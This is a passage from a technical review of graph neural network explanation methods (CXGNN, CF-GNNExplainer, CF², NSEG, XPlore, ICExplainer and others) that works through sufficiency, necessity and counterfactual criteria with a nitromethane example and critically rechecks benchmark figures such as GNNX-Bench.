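The main experiments covered images, time series and text, but not graphs. The researchers added increasing amounts of noise to good explanations, so they knew the correct order. For Grad-CAM explanations of an image classifier on CIFAR-100, they calculated the correlation between that order and the necessity scores over a range of explanation sizes, with −1 as the ideal. F-Fidelity scored −0.60, robust fidelity 0.20, ordinary deletion 0.81 and ROAR 0.99, so the last two ranked noisier explanations above better ones. With another type of explanation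 for the same classifier, both F-Fidelity and robust fidelity scored −1.00. On text, ordinary deletion was already nearly perfect in most tests, and the researchers recommend the simpler scores for models that tolerate missing inputs well.

They also prove that F-Fidelity can be used to find how large an explanation should be. If an explainer ranks the features correctly and the most important ones form a distinct group, the necessity score rises as the explanation grows to include that group and eventually falls as less important features are added. The proof assumes that features within a group are interchangeable and that the fine-tuned model handles missing inputs correctly.

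Like a generator, fine-tuning adds something new to what is being tested. F-Fidelity measures the fine-tuned copy, which may rely on different evidence from the original network. If the original depends entirely on nitro groups, training the copy on molecules with missing nitro bonds would tend to make it use other clues as well. An explanation that is accurate for the copy could then be wrong for the original.

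### Causes of the output and causes in the world

All of these methods concern the network's output. Janzing and colleagues emphasise that treating inputs as causes of an output does not imply anything about causal relations among the features of the real object. To learn whether a nitro group makes a compound mutagenic, a chemist would have to make a similar compound without the group and run the Ames test on both.

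The chemist's answer can differ from the network's even if the deletion score is free of OOD effects. If only nitro groups cause mutations, but the network relies on the nitrogen–carbon bonds that usually accompany them, a faithful explanation should highlight those bonds. The user could then see that the network has learned a shortcut.

Wang and colleagues sometimes blur this distinction. They describe the nitrogen–carbon bond as spuriously correlated with mutagenicity, which is a claim about molecules, but they support it with a fact about the network, that the bond alone doesn't recover the prediction. They also criticise other explainers for highlighting trees in a street scene, on the grounds that trees and streets often occur together, but a network trained on such scenes might use the trees.

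### CXGNN's charge against earlier explainers

Behnam and Wang (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models*, argue that almost all earlier explainers are based on association. They call Gem, RC-Explainer and OrphicX "causality-inspired" but say these methods do not provide causal explanations. One reason they give is that Gem is based on Granger causality, which can only show that one variable helps predict another.

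That criticism is sound for observational data, where two variables can predict each other because they share a cause. It doesn't apply to deleting an edge and rerunning a network, because the experimenter sets the input. The resulting score measures a causal effect on the output, even if part of that effect occurs because the reduced graph is unlike the training data.

This criticism applies more strongly to Gem's auto-encoder and RC-Explainer's policy network. Both learned from interventions, but their explanations of new graphs are predictions of what interventions would show, because neither tests any deletions on those graphs.

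Behnam and Wang illustrate the danger with a dataset in which house patterns often occur on trees. A GNN might learn to recognise the tree instead of the house, and they argue that a causal explainer should still find the house. That would identify the cause of the label in the data, but if the network relies on the tree, it would be the wrong explanation of the network's prediction.

Their own method, CXGNN, works as follows:

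1. Choose a reference node and take the nodes within a few edges of it.
2. Represent the unknown influences of these nodes and their edges as random variables.
3. Train a small neural network, called a neural causal model, to predict the reference node's label from those variables.
4. Repeat for every node, and find the one whose model gives the highest "expressivity", which for labels of 0 and 1 is the predicted probability of a 1.
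5. Return the neighbourhood of that node as the explanation.

Neither of the two printed algorithms runs the target GNN. The neural causal models are trained on node labels, which in the artificial graphs are 1 for nodes in the planted pattern and 0 for all others. The method therefore uses information about the correct answer that Gem and RC-Explainer don't. Two GNNs that gave a graph the same class for different reasons would get the same explanation.

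A worked example in the appendix also raises doubts about the causal calculations. To find the probability that node $A$ is 1 after setting node $C$ to 1, Behnam and Wang add a probability conditional on $C = 1$ to one conditional on $C = 0$, obtaining $0.25 + 0.33 = 0.58$. But no cases with $C = 0$ remain once $C$ is set to 1, and adding probabilities with different conditions can give a total above 1.

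CXGNN's main advantage in the experiments was in matching the planted pattern exactly. These are some of the results, in percentages:

| | Gem | RC-Explainer | CXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with house: pattern nodes found | 96.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Tree with house: explanation nodes in the pattern | 38.8 | 45.5 | 61.7 |
| Tree with house: exact matches | 2.5 | 0.0 | 99.4 |
| Tree with cycle: pattern nodes found | 95.5 | 100.0 | 82.7 |
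| Tree with cycle: exact matches | 1.2 | 0.0 | 61.2 |

Behnam and Wang attribute the other methods' low match rates to spurious correlations, but RC-Explainer found every node of the house and failed to match because it also returned other nodes. Its 45.5% is 5/11, the score an explainer would get by returning the five-node house and six extra nodes each time. An explainer that returns a fixed number of edges will often fail this test even if it ranks the pattern's edges first.

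CXGNN's figures for the tree with a house are inconsistent. Every node of an exactly matching explanation belongs to the pattern, so if 99.4% of the explanations match exactly, the average share of explanation nodes in the pattern must be at least 99.4%, but the reported average is 61.7%.

The results on real molecules have a similar problem. Behnam and Wang report match rates of 67% for benzene rings and 75% for molecules with fluoride and carbonyl groups, using a looser criterion: the explanation must lie entirely within the correct answer and be at least 60% as large. But on average, only 21% and 16% of the nodes in CXGNN's explanations belonged to the correct answer, which is far too low for either match rate to be right.

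## Sufficient subgraphs and the smallest change that flips a prediction

Researchers use "counterfactual explanation" in two ways. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng et al., 2022) classes Gem as a counterfactual method because Gem compares the network's output with and without an edge. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve et al., 2021) lists Gem as non-counterfactual because Gem returns an important subgraph rather than a change that would lead to a different prediction.

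The second use is the more common one. A flip counterfactual is a minimally changed version of the input graph that receives a different predicted class. If $f$ gives the predicted class and $d$ counts the edits, the task is

$$\min_{G'} \; d(G, G') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G') \neq f(G)$$

The corresponding task for a sufficient subgraph is

$$\min_{G_s \subseteq G} \; |G_s| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G_s) = f(G)$$

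If the explainer may only delete edges, finding a flip counterfactual means finding the smallest set of edges that passes the necessity test.

### Two answers for one molecule

In the nitromethane example, the network gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.90 on the full molecule and 0.85 on the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds alone. No single bond gives more than 0.30, so the smallest sufficient subgraph is the nitrogen–oxygen pair. Deleting either of these two bonds lowers the probability to 0.40 and flips the prediction, even though neither bond is sufficient on its own.

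The answers differ more in the earlier molecule with two nitro groups, where one complete group is enough for the prediction. The smallest sufficient subgraph is the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds in either group. The smallest change that flips the prediction is deleting one of these bonds from each group.

If adding edges to a sufficient subgraph never changes its prediction, a set of deletions flips the prediction exactly when it includes at least one edge from every sufficient subgraph. If it missed one, that subgraph would remain intact and preserve the prediction. The condition doesn't always hold in real networks, because some edges count as evidence against the predicted class.

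### CF-GNNExplainer

CF-GNNExplainer looks for the fewest edge deletions that change a node's predicted class:

1. Give every edge in the node's computation graph an adjustable value, starting at 1.
2. Apply a sigmoid to each value, keep the edges that score at least 0.5 and delete the rest.
3. Run the target GNN on the remaining graph. If the class has changed, save the result, unless an earlier one needed fewer deletions.
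4. Adjust the values by gradient descent and repeat. Lucic and colleagues used 500 rounds.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbf{1}[f(G') = f(G)]\,\ln p(\hat{y} \mid G') + \beta\, d(G, G')$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the original class, $d$ is the number of deleted edges and $\beta$ sets the price of a deletion. While the class stays the same, the first term rewards lowering its probability. Once the class changes, only the second term remains, and it pushes the deleted edges back in. (The printed algorithm adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, which would increase the loss. This is probably a slip.)

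Unlike Gem and GNNExplainer, the method doesn't require the user to choose the size of the explanation. Lucic and colleagues compared it with random deletion and with deleting GNNExplainer's top-ranked subgraph of the same size as the planted pattern.

| | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid | BA-Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer: predictions flipped | 79% | 93% | 61% |
| CF-GNNExplainer: average edges deleted | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
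| Random deletion: predictions flipped | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random deletion: average edges deleted | 4.7 | 9.1 | 503 |
| Deleting GNNExplainer's subgraph: predictions flipped | 45% | 65% | 18% |

Random deletion flipped every prediction, so every node had at least one set of deletions that worked. When CF-GNNExplainer failed, as it did for 39% of the nodes in BA-Shapes, its search had missed such a set. GNNExplainer's low score is weaker evidence against it, since Lucic and colleagues acknowledge that its designers did not intend it for this task.

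They also report an accuracy of at least 94%. An explanation counts as correct if every deleted edge belongs to the planted pattern, so deleting two edges of a six-edge cycle is scored as fully correct even though it does not identify the other four.

RCExplainer, by Bajaj and colleagues, models the network's decision regions to find a robust set of edges whose removal changes the prediction, according to *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022). It is a different method from the similarly named RC-Explainer.

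### CF²

Tan and colleagues argue that a sufficient subgraph can contain superfluous edges, while a necessary one can contain only part of the real explanation. In one of their molecules, the sufficient subgraph covers the nitrobenzene structure and parts of other carbon rings. The necessary one has three edges, just enough to break the nitrobenzene structure when deleted. Their method, CF², looks for a small subgraph that is both sufficient and necessary.

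Let $p$ be the probability of the predicted class on the candidate alone, and $p'$ that of the strongest competing class. Let $q$ and $q'$ be the same probabilities on the complement. The two losses are

$$L_f = \max(0,\; \gamma + p' - p) \qquad\qquad L_c = \max(0,\; \gamma + q - q')$$

and the objective is

$$\min_{M, F} \; \|M\|_1 + \|F\|_1 + \lambda\big[\alpha L_f + (1 - \alpha) L_c\big]$$

$M$ and $F$ are masks over the edges and node features, and their norms measure the size of the explanation. The margin $\gamma$ is 0.5. With two classes, $L_f$ is zero when the predicted class has a probability of at least 0.75 on the candidate, and $L_c$ is zero when that class has a probability of at most 0.25 on the complement.

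A higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to sufficiency, and a higher $\lambda$ gives more weight to passing the tests than to keeping the explanation small. Here are the values for nitromethane with $\alpha = 0.6$, the paper's setting, ignoring the feature mask:

| Candidate | Bonds | $L_f$ | $L_c$ | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.18 |
| One nitrogen–oxygen bond | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
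| Both nitrogen–oxygen bonds | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| All three bonds | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nitrogen–oxygen pair has the lowest total if $\lambda$ is between about 1.8 and 25. The best explanation is empty below that range and the whole molecule above it. Tan and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 20 and 1,000, depending on the dataset. They found that $\alpha$ had little effect on the results as long as both tests had some weight.

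They measured the probability of sufficiency and the probability of necessity, which are the shares of explanations that pass each test. One dataset was a subset of the mutagenicity data containing only mutagens with a nitro group on a benzene ring and non-mutagens without one.

| | Sufficient | Necessary | Average edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 100% | 97% | 15.0 |
| GNNExplainer | 97% | 72% | 15 |
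| Gem | 76% | 83% | 15 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 7% | 96% | 7.7 |

The two kinds of explanation can differ greatly, as CF-GNNExplainer's row shows. Deleting the edges it chose almost always changed the prediction, but keeping only those edges almost never preserved it. CF² passed both tests, although its explanations used nearly half of the average molecule. Nitrobenzene has nine bonds, not counting those to hydrogen.

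CF² also has an advantage in this comparison because it optimises what the tests measure. However, on all three datasets with a known answer (the planted pattern or nitrobenzene), the four methods ranked in the same order by combined test score as by how well they matched that answer.

The printed combined score of 72.8% for GNNExplainer's feature explanations on a citation network is wrong. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two shares, which are 99.5% and 71.64% here, so it should be 83.3%. CF² scored 83.6% on the same test, which reduces its lead from 10.8 percentage points to 0.3.

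### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

CF² needs a setting for the balance between its two tests. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, replace the balance with a single quantity from causal inference, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS):

$$\mathrm{PNS}(G_s) = P\big(Y_{G_s} = \hat{y} \;\text{ and }\; Y_{\text{not } G_s} \neq \hat{y}\big)$$

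This is the probability that the predicted class would occur with the explanation and would not occur without it. The network's output probabilities serve as the chances of each outcome. Two separate runs give the chance of each event but not the chance of both together, so Cai and colleagues use a lower bound. Two events with probabilities $a$ and $b$ must coincide with a probability of at least $a + b - 1$, which gives

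$$\mathrm{PNS}(G_s) \geq \max\big\{0,\; P(Y_{G_s} = \hat{y}) + P(Y_{\text{not } G_s} \neq \hat{y}) - 1\big\}$$

In nitromethane, the nitrogen–oxygen pair keeps the class with probability 0.85. If "not $G_s$" means the carbon–nitrogen bond alone, the class is lost with probability 0.70. The PNS is then at least $0.85 + 0.70 - 1 = 0.55$ and at most 0.70. It equals the lower bound if there is no case in which the class would occur without the explanation but not with it.

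Cai and colleagues define "not $G_s$" more broadly, as any set of edges other than $G_s$. Their method, NSEG, therefore maximises

$$p(\hat{y} \mid G_s) - \mathbb{E}_{\bar{G}}\big[p(\hat{y} \mid \bar{G})\big]$$

where $\bar{G}$ is a random alternative. They suggest giving every alternative the same probability, but then necessity no longer affects the ranking. The average over all the other edge sets is nearly the same for every candidate, and the small difference favours candidates with a high output of their own. In nitromethane, the nitrogen–oxygen pair would score $0.85 - 0.40 = 0.45$ and the whole molecule $0.90 - 0.39 = 0.51$.

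The algorithm they actually use avoids this if the noise is modest. It gives each edge a mask weight, reverses the weights to get the complement, and adds random noise to produce alternatives that resemble the complement. It can also mask node features, and it penalises large masks. For one compound, the explanation scored 0.93 for "mutagenic", while alternatives with different edges, different features or both scored 0.41, 0.38 and 0.44.

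The results below are harmonic means of the two test scores, in percent, calculated after converting each mask to whole edges. MSRC_21 contains graphs of photographs in 20 classes.

| | NSEG, edges only | CF² | CF-GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 86.9 | 43.7 | 33.2 |
| Tree-Cycles | 39.3 | 43.0 | 46.0 |
| Tree-Grid | 99.6 | 48.8 | 31.7 |
| Mutagenicity | 98.6 | 97.9 | 3.7 |
| MSRC_21 | 78.8 | 64.2 | 12.7 |

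NSEG did much better than CF² on two of the artificial datasets but was less than one point ahead on the molecules. GNNExplainer beat NSEG on MSRC_21, scoring 92.6. On Tree-Cycles, a version of NSEG that optimised necessity alone scored 64.8. Cai and colleagues attribute the full method's low score on Tree-Cycles to the conversion to whole edges.

CF-GNNExplainer's result on the molecules is suspicious. Deleting its explanations changed only 3% of the predictions, compared with 96% in Tan and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different molecules and target GNNs, but a method that searches directly for deletions that flip the prediction should not fail so often. The cause may be how the researchers converted its output into a mask.

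### Adding edges and changing features

These methods all date from 2021 and 2022, and they find explanations within the original graph. Deletion can't produce every kind of graph. For example, deleting edges from a tree never creates a cycle, so a network that recognised cycles perfectly would keep its prediction for a tree whichever edges the explainer deleted.

*Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis et al., 2026) extends CF-GNNExplainer to edge insertions and feature changes. CF-GNNExplainer multiplies its mask by the adjacency matrix, so an absent edge stays at 0 whatever the mask's value. The new method, XPlore, adjusts a value for every pair of nodes, including pairs with no edge, and multiplies the node features by a second mask.

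On a set of trees with and without cycles attached, CF-GNNExplainer changed the prediction for 50.0% of graphs, all of them without cycles. These graphs still resembled trees after editing, and De Sanctis and colleagues attribute the changed predictions to the network's unreliable response to out-of-distribution graphs. Allowing insertions raised the share of changed predictions to 99.7%. On the 188 molecules in MUTAG, insertions raised it from 10.1% to 45.7%, and feature changes raised it further to 67.6%.

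The feature changes are limited, however, because multiplication can't change a 0. Carbon's vector (1,0,0) could become (1.4,0,0), which represents no element, but it could never become nitrogen's (0,1,0). De Sanctis and colleagues also note that the edited molecules may violate the rules of chemical bonding.

XPlore reportedly raises validity by 17.3 percentage points on average and fidelity by 15.0, compared with the second-best method. Validity is the share of graphs whose predicted class changes. Fidelity is the share that the network classified correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it. Elsewhere, the paper gives the gains as 15.1 and 14.0 points. For validity, the 17.3-point gain matches the first 14 datasets in the results table, and the 15.1-point gain matches all 18.

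Neither measure accounts for the size of the edit. XPlore changed every prediction on a version of BA-Shapes, but its edits averaged 7.6 times the size of the original graph. RSGG-CE, the second-best method, changed 91% of predictions with edits averaging a third of the graph's size.

XPlore's starting point may explain this. It sets each absent edge to 0 plus a little random noise, and the printed algorithm includes any edge whose value is 0 or more, so about half the absent edges would appear in the first step. These graphs have 64 nodes, 64 edges and 1,952 unconnected pairs. The first step would add about 976 edges, 7.6 times the number of nodes and edges combined, which is too large an edit to identify a minimal change.

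### Staying close to the data

Large edits make it hard to tell whether a prediction changed because of the evidence or because the edited graph is out-of-distribution. Chen, He and colleagues address this in *Generating In-Distribution Counterfactual Explanation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) with ICExplainer, which uses a diffusion model, a type of model that learns to generate data by reversing the gradual addition of noise.

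ICExplainer first flips edges at random until the graph resembles a random one. A denoising network then learns to recover a clean graph from the noisy versions, using a compressed summary of the original. The loss rewards both a faithful reconstruction and a change of class. The network outputs a probability for every possible edge, and ICExplainer samples the edited graph from these probabilities.

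| On MUTAG | Predictions flipped | Share of the graph changed |
|---|---|---|
| ICExplainer | 84.3% | 4.9% |
| CF² | 76.0% | 45.9% |
| D4Explainer, an earlier diffusion method | 68.4% | 10.4% |

A typical MUTAG molecule has about 20 bonds, so 4.9% is one bond and 45.9% is about nine. CF² was at a disadvantage because it also tries to make its subgraph sufficient, which usually takes more edges than flipping the prediction does. The figures for baselines also vary greatly between papers. In De Sanctis and colleagues' experiments, CF² flipped none of the MUTAG predictions.

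Chen and colleagues tested whether the edited graphs resemble the data by comparing their degrees, clustering and spectra (the eigenvalues of a matrix that represents the graph) with those of the originals. On MUTAG, the total distance was 0.163 for ICExplainer, 0.168 for the next best method and 0.277 for CF². Part of the gap to CF² is due to the size of the edits, since changing one bond has little effect on most of these statistics. None of the measures shows whether an edited molecule is chemically possible.

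The same terms have different meanings in these papers:

| Method's paper | "Fidelity" | "Sparsity" |
|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | Share of predictions that stay the same (lower is better) | Share of edges left in place (higher is better) |
| XPlore | Share of correct predictions that become wrong (higher is better) | Size of the edit relative to the graph (lower is better) |
| ICExplainer | Fall in confidence in the original class (higher is better) | Share of the graph changed (lower is better) |

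### Starting from a sufficient subgraph

Villia, Gouidis and colleagues (2026), in *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, use one kind of explanation to find the other. Their method has four main steps:

1. Run SubgraphX to find the subgraph that supports the prediction.
2. Delete a few randomly chosen edges from that subgraph, or none.
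3. Use a second GNN, trained to predict missing edges, to propose likely additions, and add a few of them.
4. Run the target GNN. If the class has changed, keep the result, and rank all such results by the fall in confidence and the number of edits.

The second GNN can also take a target class as input, so that it proposes edges typical of that class. Users can rule out impossible edges during its training.

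It is reasonable for this design to start with the sufficient subgraph, because if adding edges to that subgraph never changes the predicted class, every flip made by deletions alone must remove part of it. Removing part of it may not be enough to flip the prediction, though. In the molecule with two nitro groups, deleting bonds from one group leaves the other intact, so the method would have to find an addition that changes the class.

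On BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain, the method changed 81% of predictions with an average of 3 edits. D4Explainer changed 90% with 10.5, and CF² changed 22% with 2.1.

On the artificial datasets, a simple search that tried random edits, smallest first, did better than the new method. It changed every prediction with an average of 1.0 to 1.3 edits, while the new method changed 71% to 100% of predictions with 1.2 to 1.8. The simple search took up to 14 seconds per graph, while SubgraphX alone took over 30 seconds without the optional step that first removes unlikely edges. A guided search has the advantage on larger graphs. On BBBP, the simple search ran out of time on many molecules and changed only 65% of predictions.

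Villia and colleagues also measured how many of the edits touched the planted pattern. Their method scored between 0.86 and 0.98, and most baselines scored 0.6 or less. They say it beat every baseline on all the artificial datasets, but on one of them CF² scored 0.97 and the four versions of their method scored 0.87 to 0.94.

### Understanding a decision or changing it

A chemist who wants to know why a network classed a compound as mutagenic needs a sufficient subgraph, which shows the evidence that produces the prediction. If the chemist wants to redesign the compound so that the network no longer predicts mutagenicity, a flip counterfactual is more useful, provided the edit is chemically possible. Deleting one nitrogen–oxygen bond from nitromethane, for example, changes the prediction but leaves an oxygen atom unattached.

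When a prediction depends on something missing, a sufficient subgraph may not even help explain it. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that approves a loan if the applicant has an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 and three connections, so the network rejects her. It would also reject her with no connections, so the smallest sufficient subgraph is empty. Adding one connection would change the decision, but no deletion can, because deletions only reduce the number of connections.

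That answer is useful to Alice only if she can act on it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a link to a billionaire would change the decision but is implausible. Their method therefore penalises unrealistic changes to the graph and searches for a feasible connection to a peer. Lucic and colleagues advise treating counterfactuals that flip a prediction as candidate changes, since what a person can do depends on the circumstances.

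## How these explainers perform in comparative tests

Nobody knows which bonds a trained network uses, so researchers have to grade explanations indirectly. *Zorro* (2021), which introduced another GNN explainer, describes three ways to do this: measuring general properties of explanations on real graphs, removing parts of the graphs and retraining the network, and planting a known pattern in artificial graphs. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

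### Fidelity, sparsity and stability

Fidelity scores average the sufficiency and necessity tests over a dataset. For $N$ graphs,

$$\text{Fid}_- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p(\hat{y}_i \mid G_i) - p(\hat{y}_i \mid G_{s,i})\big] \qquad \text{Fid}_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p(\hat{y}_i \mid G_i) - p(\hat{y}_i \mid G_i \setminus G_{s,i})\big]$$

A low fidelity− and a high fidelity+ are best, as in the PyTorch Geometric version, which counts changed predictions instead of averaging changes in probability. For the nitromethane example, the scores are:

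| Explanation | Output on the explanation | Output on the rest | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One nitrogen–oxygen bond | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Carbon–nitrogen bond | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Both nitrogen–oxygen bonds | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Whole molecule | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.70 |

The nitrogen–oxygen pair does well on both measures, but the whole molecule does better still. That is why *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, treats size as an important criterion. Sparsity is usually the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out, so it is 1/3 for the pair and 0 for the whole molecule. (*BAGEL* uses the share that the explainer selects, which reverses the scale.)

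An average can hide different kinds of failure. Suppose the explanation for a second molecule is one of its two nitro groups. The network gives "mutagenic" 0.95 on the full molecule, 0.90 on the explanation and 0.90 on the rest, so fidelity− and fidelity+ are both 0.05. Averaging these scores with those for the nitrogen–oxygen pair in nitromethane gives a fidelity− of 0.05 and a fidelity+ of 0.325. The lower fidelity+ shows only that the second molecule's other nitro group can replace the chosen one, not that the explainer chose the wrong bonds.

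Stability measures how similar two explanations are when something changes between runs, such as the explainer's random seed or a few edges of the graph. A common measure is the Jaccard similarity (intersection over union) of their edges. Two random sets of ten bonds from a molecule with 31 would share about three and score about 0.2.

### When the planted pattern is the wrong answer

According to Tortorella (2025), the usual way to grade an explainer starts with a dataset that includes reference explanations. In artificial data, the reference is the planted pattern that determines the label, but the network may have learned to predict the label another way.

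Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) raised this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their argument, including a problem caused by bias terms, which are constants a network adds whatever the input. Suppose every graph is a tree with either a house or a cycle attached. A network could learn to detect cycles and use its bias terms to answer "house" whenever it finds none. Deleting the house would then leave the prediction unchanged. If the house is the ground truth, an explainer that returned it would get a perfect score even though the network ignores it, and an explainer that correctly returned nothing would score zero.

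If the pattern always surrounds the target node, an explainer can also find it without examining the network, by returning the node's nearest neighbours. According to *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), even random nodes or edges can recover the reference explanation in some existing benchmarks. That paper introduced ShapeGGen, a generator of artificial graphs meant to avoid these problems, and found that leading explainers did badly when the reference explanation was large.

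Sometimes the network can make the right prediction from only part of the pattern. A house consists of a square and a triangle that share an edge, and *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that either shape can be enough. This fits Gem's low score for ranking house edges in the OrphicX experiments, since Gem prunes edges that the network doesn't need.

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber and colleagues designed three artificial tasks to avoid these problems. The tasks are named infection, community and saturation in the paper's code. They tested gradient methods, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer on these tasks, but not Gem.

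Tan and colleagues argue that deletion tests can stand in for tests against planted patterns, because both produced similar rankings of explainers in their experiments. But the two kinds of test gave conflicting results in Wu and colleagues' experiments on trees with planted patterns.

### Rewarding and grading the same thing

RC-Explainer's reward includes a bonus for keeping the predicted class, which is also what its main accuracy measure counts. Let $c_k$ be 1 if the first $k$ edges receive the predicted class and 0 otherwise. The bonus at step $k$ is then $2c_k - 1$. The information gains add up to the difference between the first and last graphs, so if the agent ranks all $n$ edges, its total reward is

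$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k = p(\hat{y} \mid G)\,\ln\frac{p(\hat{y} \mid G)}{p(\hat{y} \mid \emptyset)} + n(2\bar{c} - 1), \qquad \bar{c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} c_k$$

The first term is the same for every order of the edges, so the order affects only $\bar{c}$, the share of explanation sizes at which the prediction stays the same. Averaged over many molecules, $\bar{c}$ is essentially the area under the accuracy curve, which Wang and colleagues calculate from ten sizes. The order with the highest total reward therefore has the largest area.

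For example, if a molecule has 30 bonds and the model classifies the explanation correctly from the third bond onwards, $\bar{c} = 28/30 = 0.93$ and the total bonus is $28 - 2 = 26$. If the model classifies it correctly one bond sooner, the bonus rises to 28 and $\bar{c}$ to 0.97.

The printed training formula uses only the immediate reward at each step, so the agent doesn't maximise this sum directly. The test graphs are also new to the agent, so a high score shows that it learned a general way to find small subgraphs that the network assigns to the right class.

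A subgraph can pass the test without showing a person why the network made its prediction. For non-mutagenic molecules, a carbon–hydrogen bond alone can pass, and a chemist could see that bond in hundreds of explanations without learning how the network distinguishes one molecule from another.

CastX and CF² have the same advantage in their own evaluations. A fairer comparison would also use measures that the explainers were not trained on.

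### GNNX-Bench

In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) tested existing explainers on common target networks and 13 datasets. Seven of the methods looked for sufficient subgraphs: Gem, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX, CF², TAGExplainer and Bajaj and colleagues' RCExplainer. They didn't test Wang and colleagues' RC-Explainer. Their standard target network was a three-layer GCN, which correctly classified 87% of the molecules in the mutagenicity data.

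One comparative test fed each explainer's top-ranked edges to the target GNN and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. SubgraphX scores subgraphs instead of edges, so the test took its best 20 subgraphs and scored each edge by how many of them contained it. SubgraphX needed about 26.5 hours for 435 molecules, or 3.7 minutes each.

No method was best on every dataset. GNNExplainer and Bajaj's RCExplainer had the highest sufficiency on average, and Kosan and colleagues recommend these two for finding sufficient subgraphs. They plot Gem's results without giving the numbers, and don't recommend Gem for any situation they consider. They attribute part of GNNExplainer's success to a loss function that directly rewards sufficiency, so the circularity affects this benchmark too.

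Kosan and colleagues also mention that Gem can return negative edge weights, although the sigmoid in its published formula allows only values between 0 and 1. The code may leave out the sigmoid. That wouldn't affect the benchmark, which uses only how the weights rank the edges.

Necessity was generally low for explanations of one to ten edges, though it rose with size. The explainers searched for sufficient subgraphs, which are not always necessary.

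In another test, Kosan and colleagues retrained the GNN on graphs with the explanations removed. Accuracy stayed close to the original, and they conclude that explainers hardly capture the real cause of the predictions. But the retrained network, like F-Fidelity's fine-tuned copy, may rely on different evidence from the original, so the test shows only that the data contain other useful evidence.

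Retraining on the explanations alone has the same weakness as ROAR, because the explainer's choice of edges can leak the class. On the mutagenicity data, networks trained on SubgraphX's one-edge explanations had 1.11 times the original accuracy. Kosan and colleagues call the SubgraphX figures unreliable because they come from few graphs, but leakage could also have raised the accuracy.

### Stability in GNNX-Bench

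Kosan and colleagues ran five of the explainers, but not Gem, with three random seeds each and compared the top ten edges. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity over the three pairs of runs and, for comparison, the approximate score for choosing edges at random in a graph of average size.

| | Mutagenicity | AIDS molecules | IMDB-B film networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
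| PGExplainer | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| TAGExplainer | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| CF² | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Bajaj's RCExplainer | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Random choice | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The high scores on the AIDS data partly reflect the small size of the molecules. The molecules have about 16 bonds on average, so any two sets of ten bonds must overlap heavily. On the mutagenicity data, GNNExplainer's 0.47 means that two runs agreed on about six of the ten edges.

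Different explanations can still be equally good. In the molecule with two nitro groups, one run could return the first group and another the second. The two explanations would have a similarity of 0, even though each group is sufficient on its own. Kosan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, because the sufficiency of GNNExplainer's explanations hardly changed between runs. Showing a user only one explanation would hide the others.

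Similarity across network architectures is harder to interpret. On the mutagenicity data, the similarity between explanations for a GCN and a GIN ranged from 0.25 for TAGExplainer to 0.65 for PGExplainer. If the two networks rely on different bonds, a faithful explainer should give different explanations, so a low value is not necessarily a weakness, although Kosan and colleagues treat it as one.

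Adding random edges to the graphs also changed the explanations. Methods trained on many graphs were more stable than GNNExplainer and CF², which fit each graph separately. PGExplainer was among the most stable methods but consistently had poor sufficiency on the test graphs.

### Chemical validity

GNNX-Bench also covered four methods that look for flip counterfactuals. For whole graphs, Kosan and colleagues tested CF², Bajaj's RCExplainer and CLEAR, which generates an edited graph with a variational auto-encoder. These are some of the results, with the average number of edits in brackets:

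| Predictions flipped | Mutagenicity | MUTAG | AIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajaj's RCExplainer | 60% (1.0) | 60% (1.1) | 9% (1.0) |
| CF² | 50% (2.8) | 10% (1.0) | 2% (5.3) |
| CLEAR | Out of memory | 45% (17.2) | 16% (165) |

CLEAR flipped the most predictions on the AIDS data, but with about ten times as many edits as the average molecule has bonds.

In Kosan and colleagues' node classification tests, CF-GNNExplainer outperformed CF² on Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid. On BA-Shapes, CF² needed more edits but flipped 75% of predictions, compared with 63% for CF-GNNExplainer. Their claim that CF-GNNExplainer consistently outperformed CF² therefore does not fully hold on BA-Shapes.

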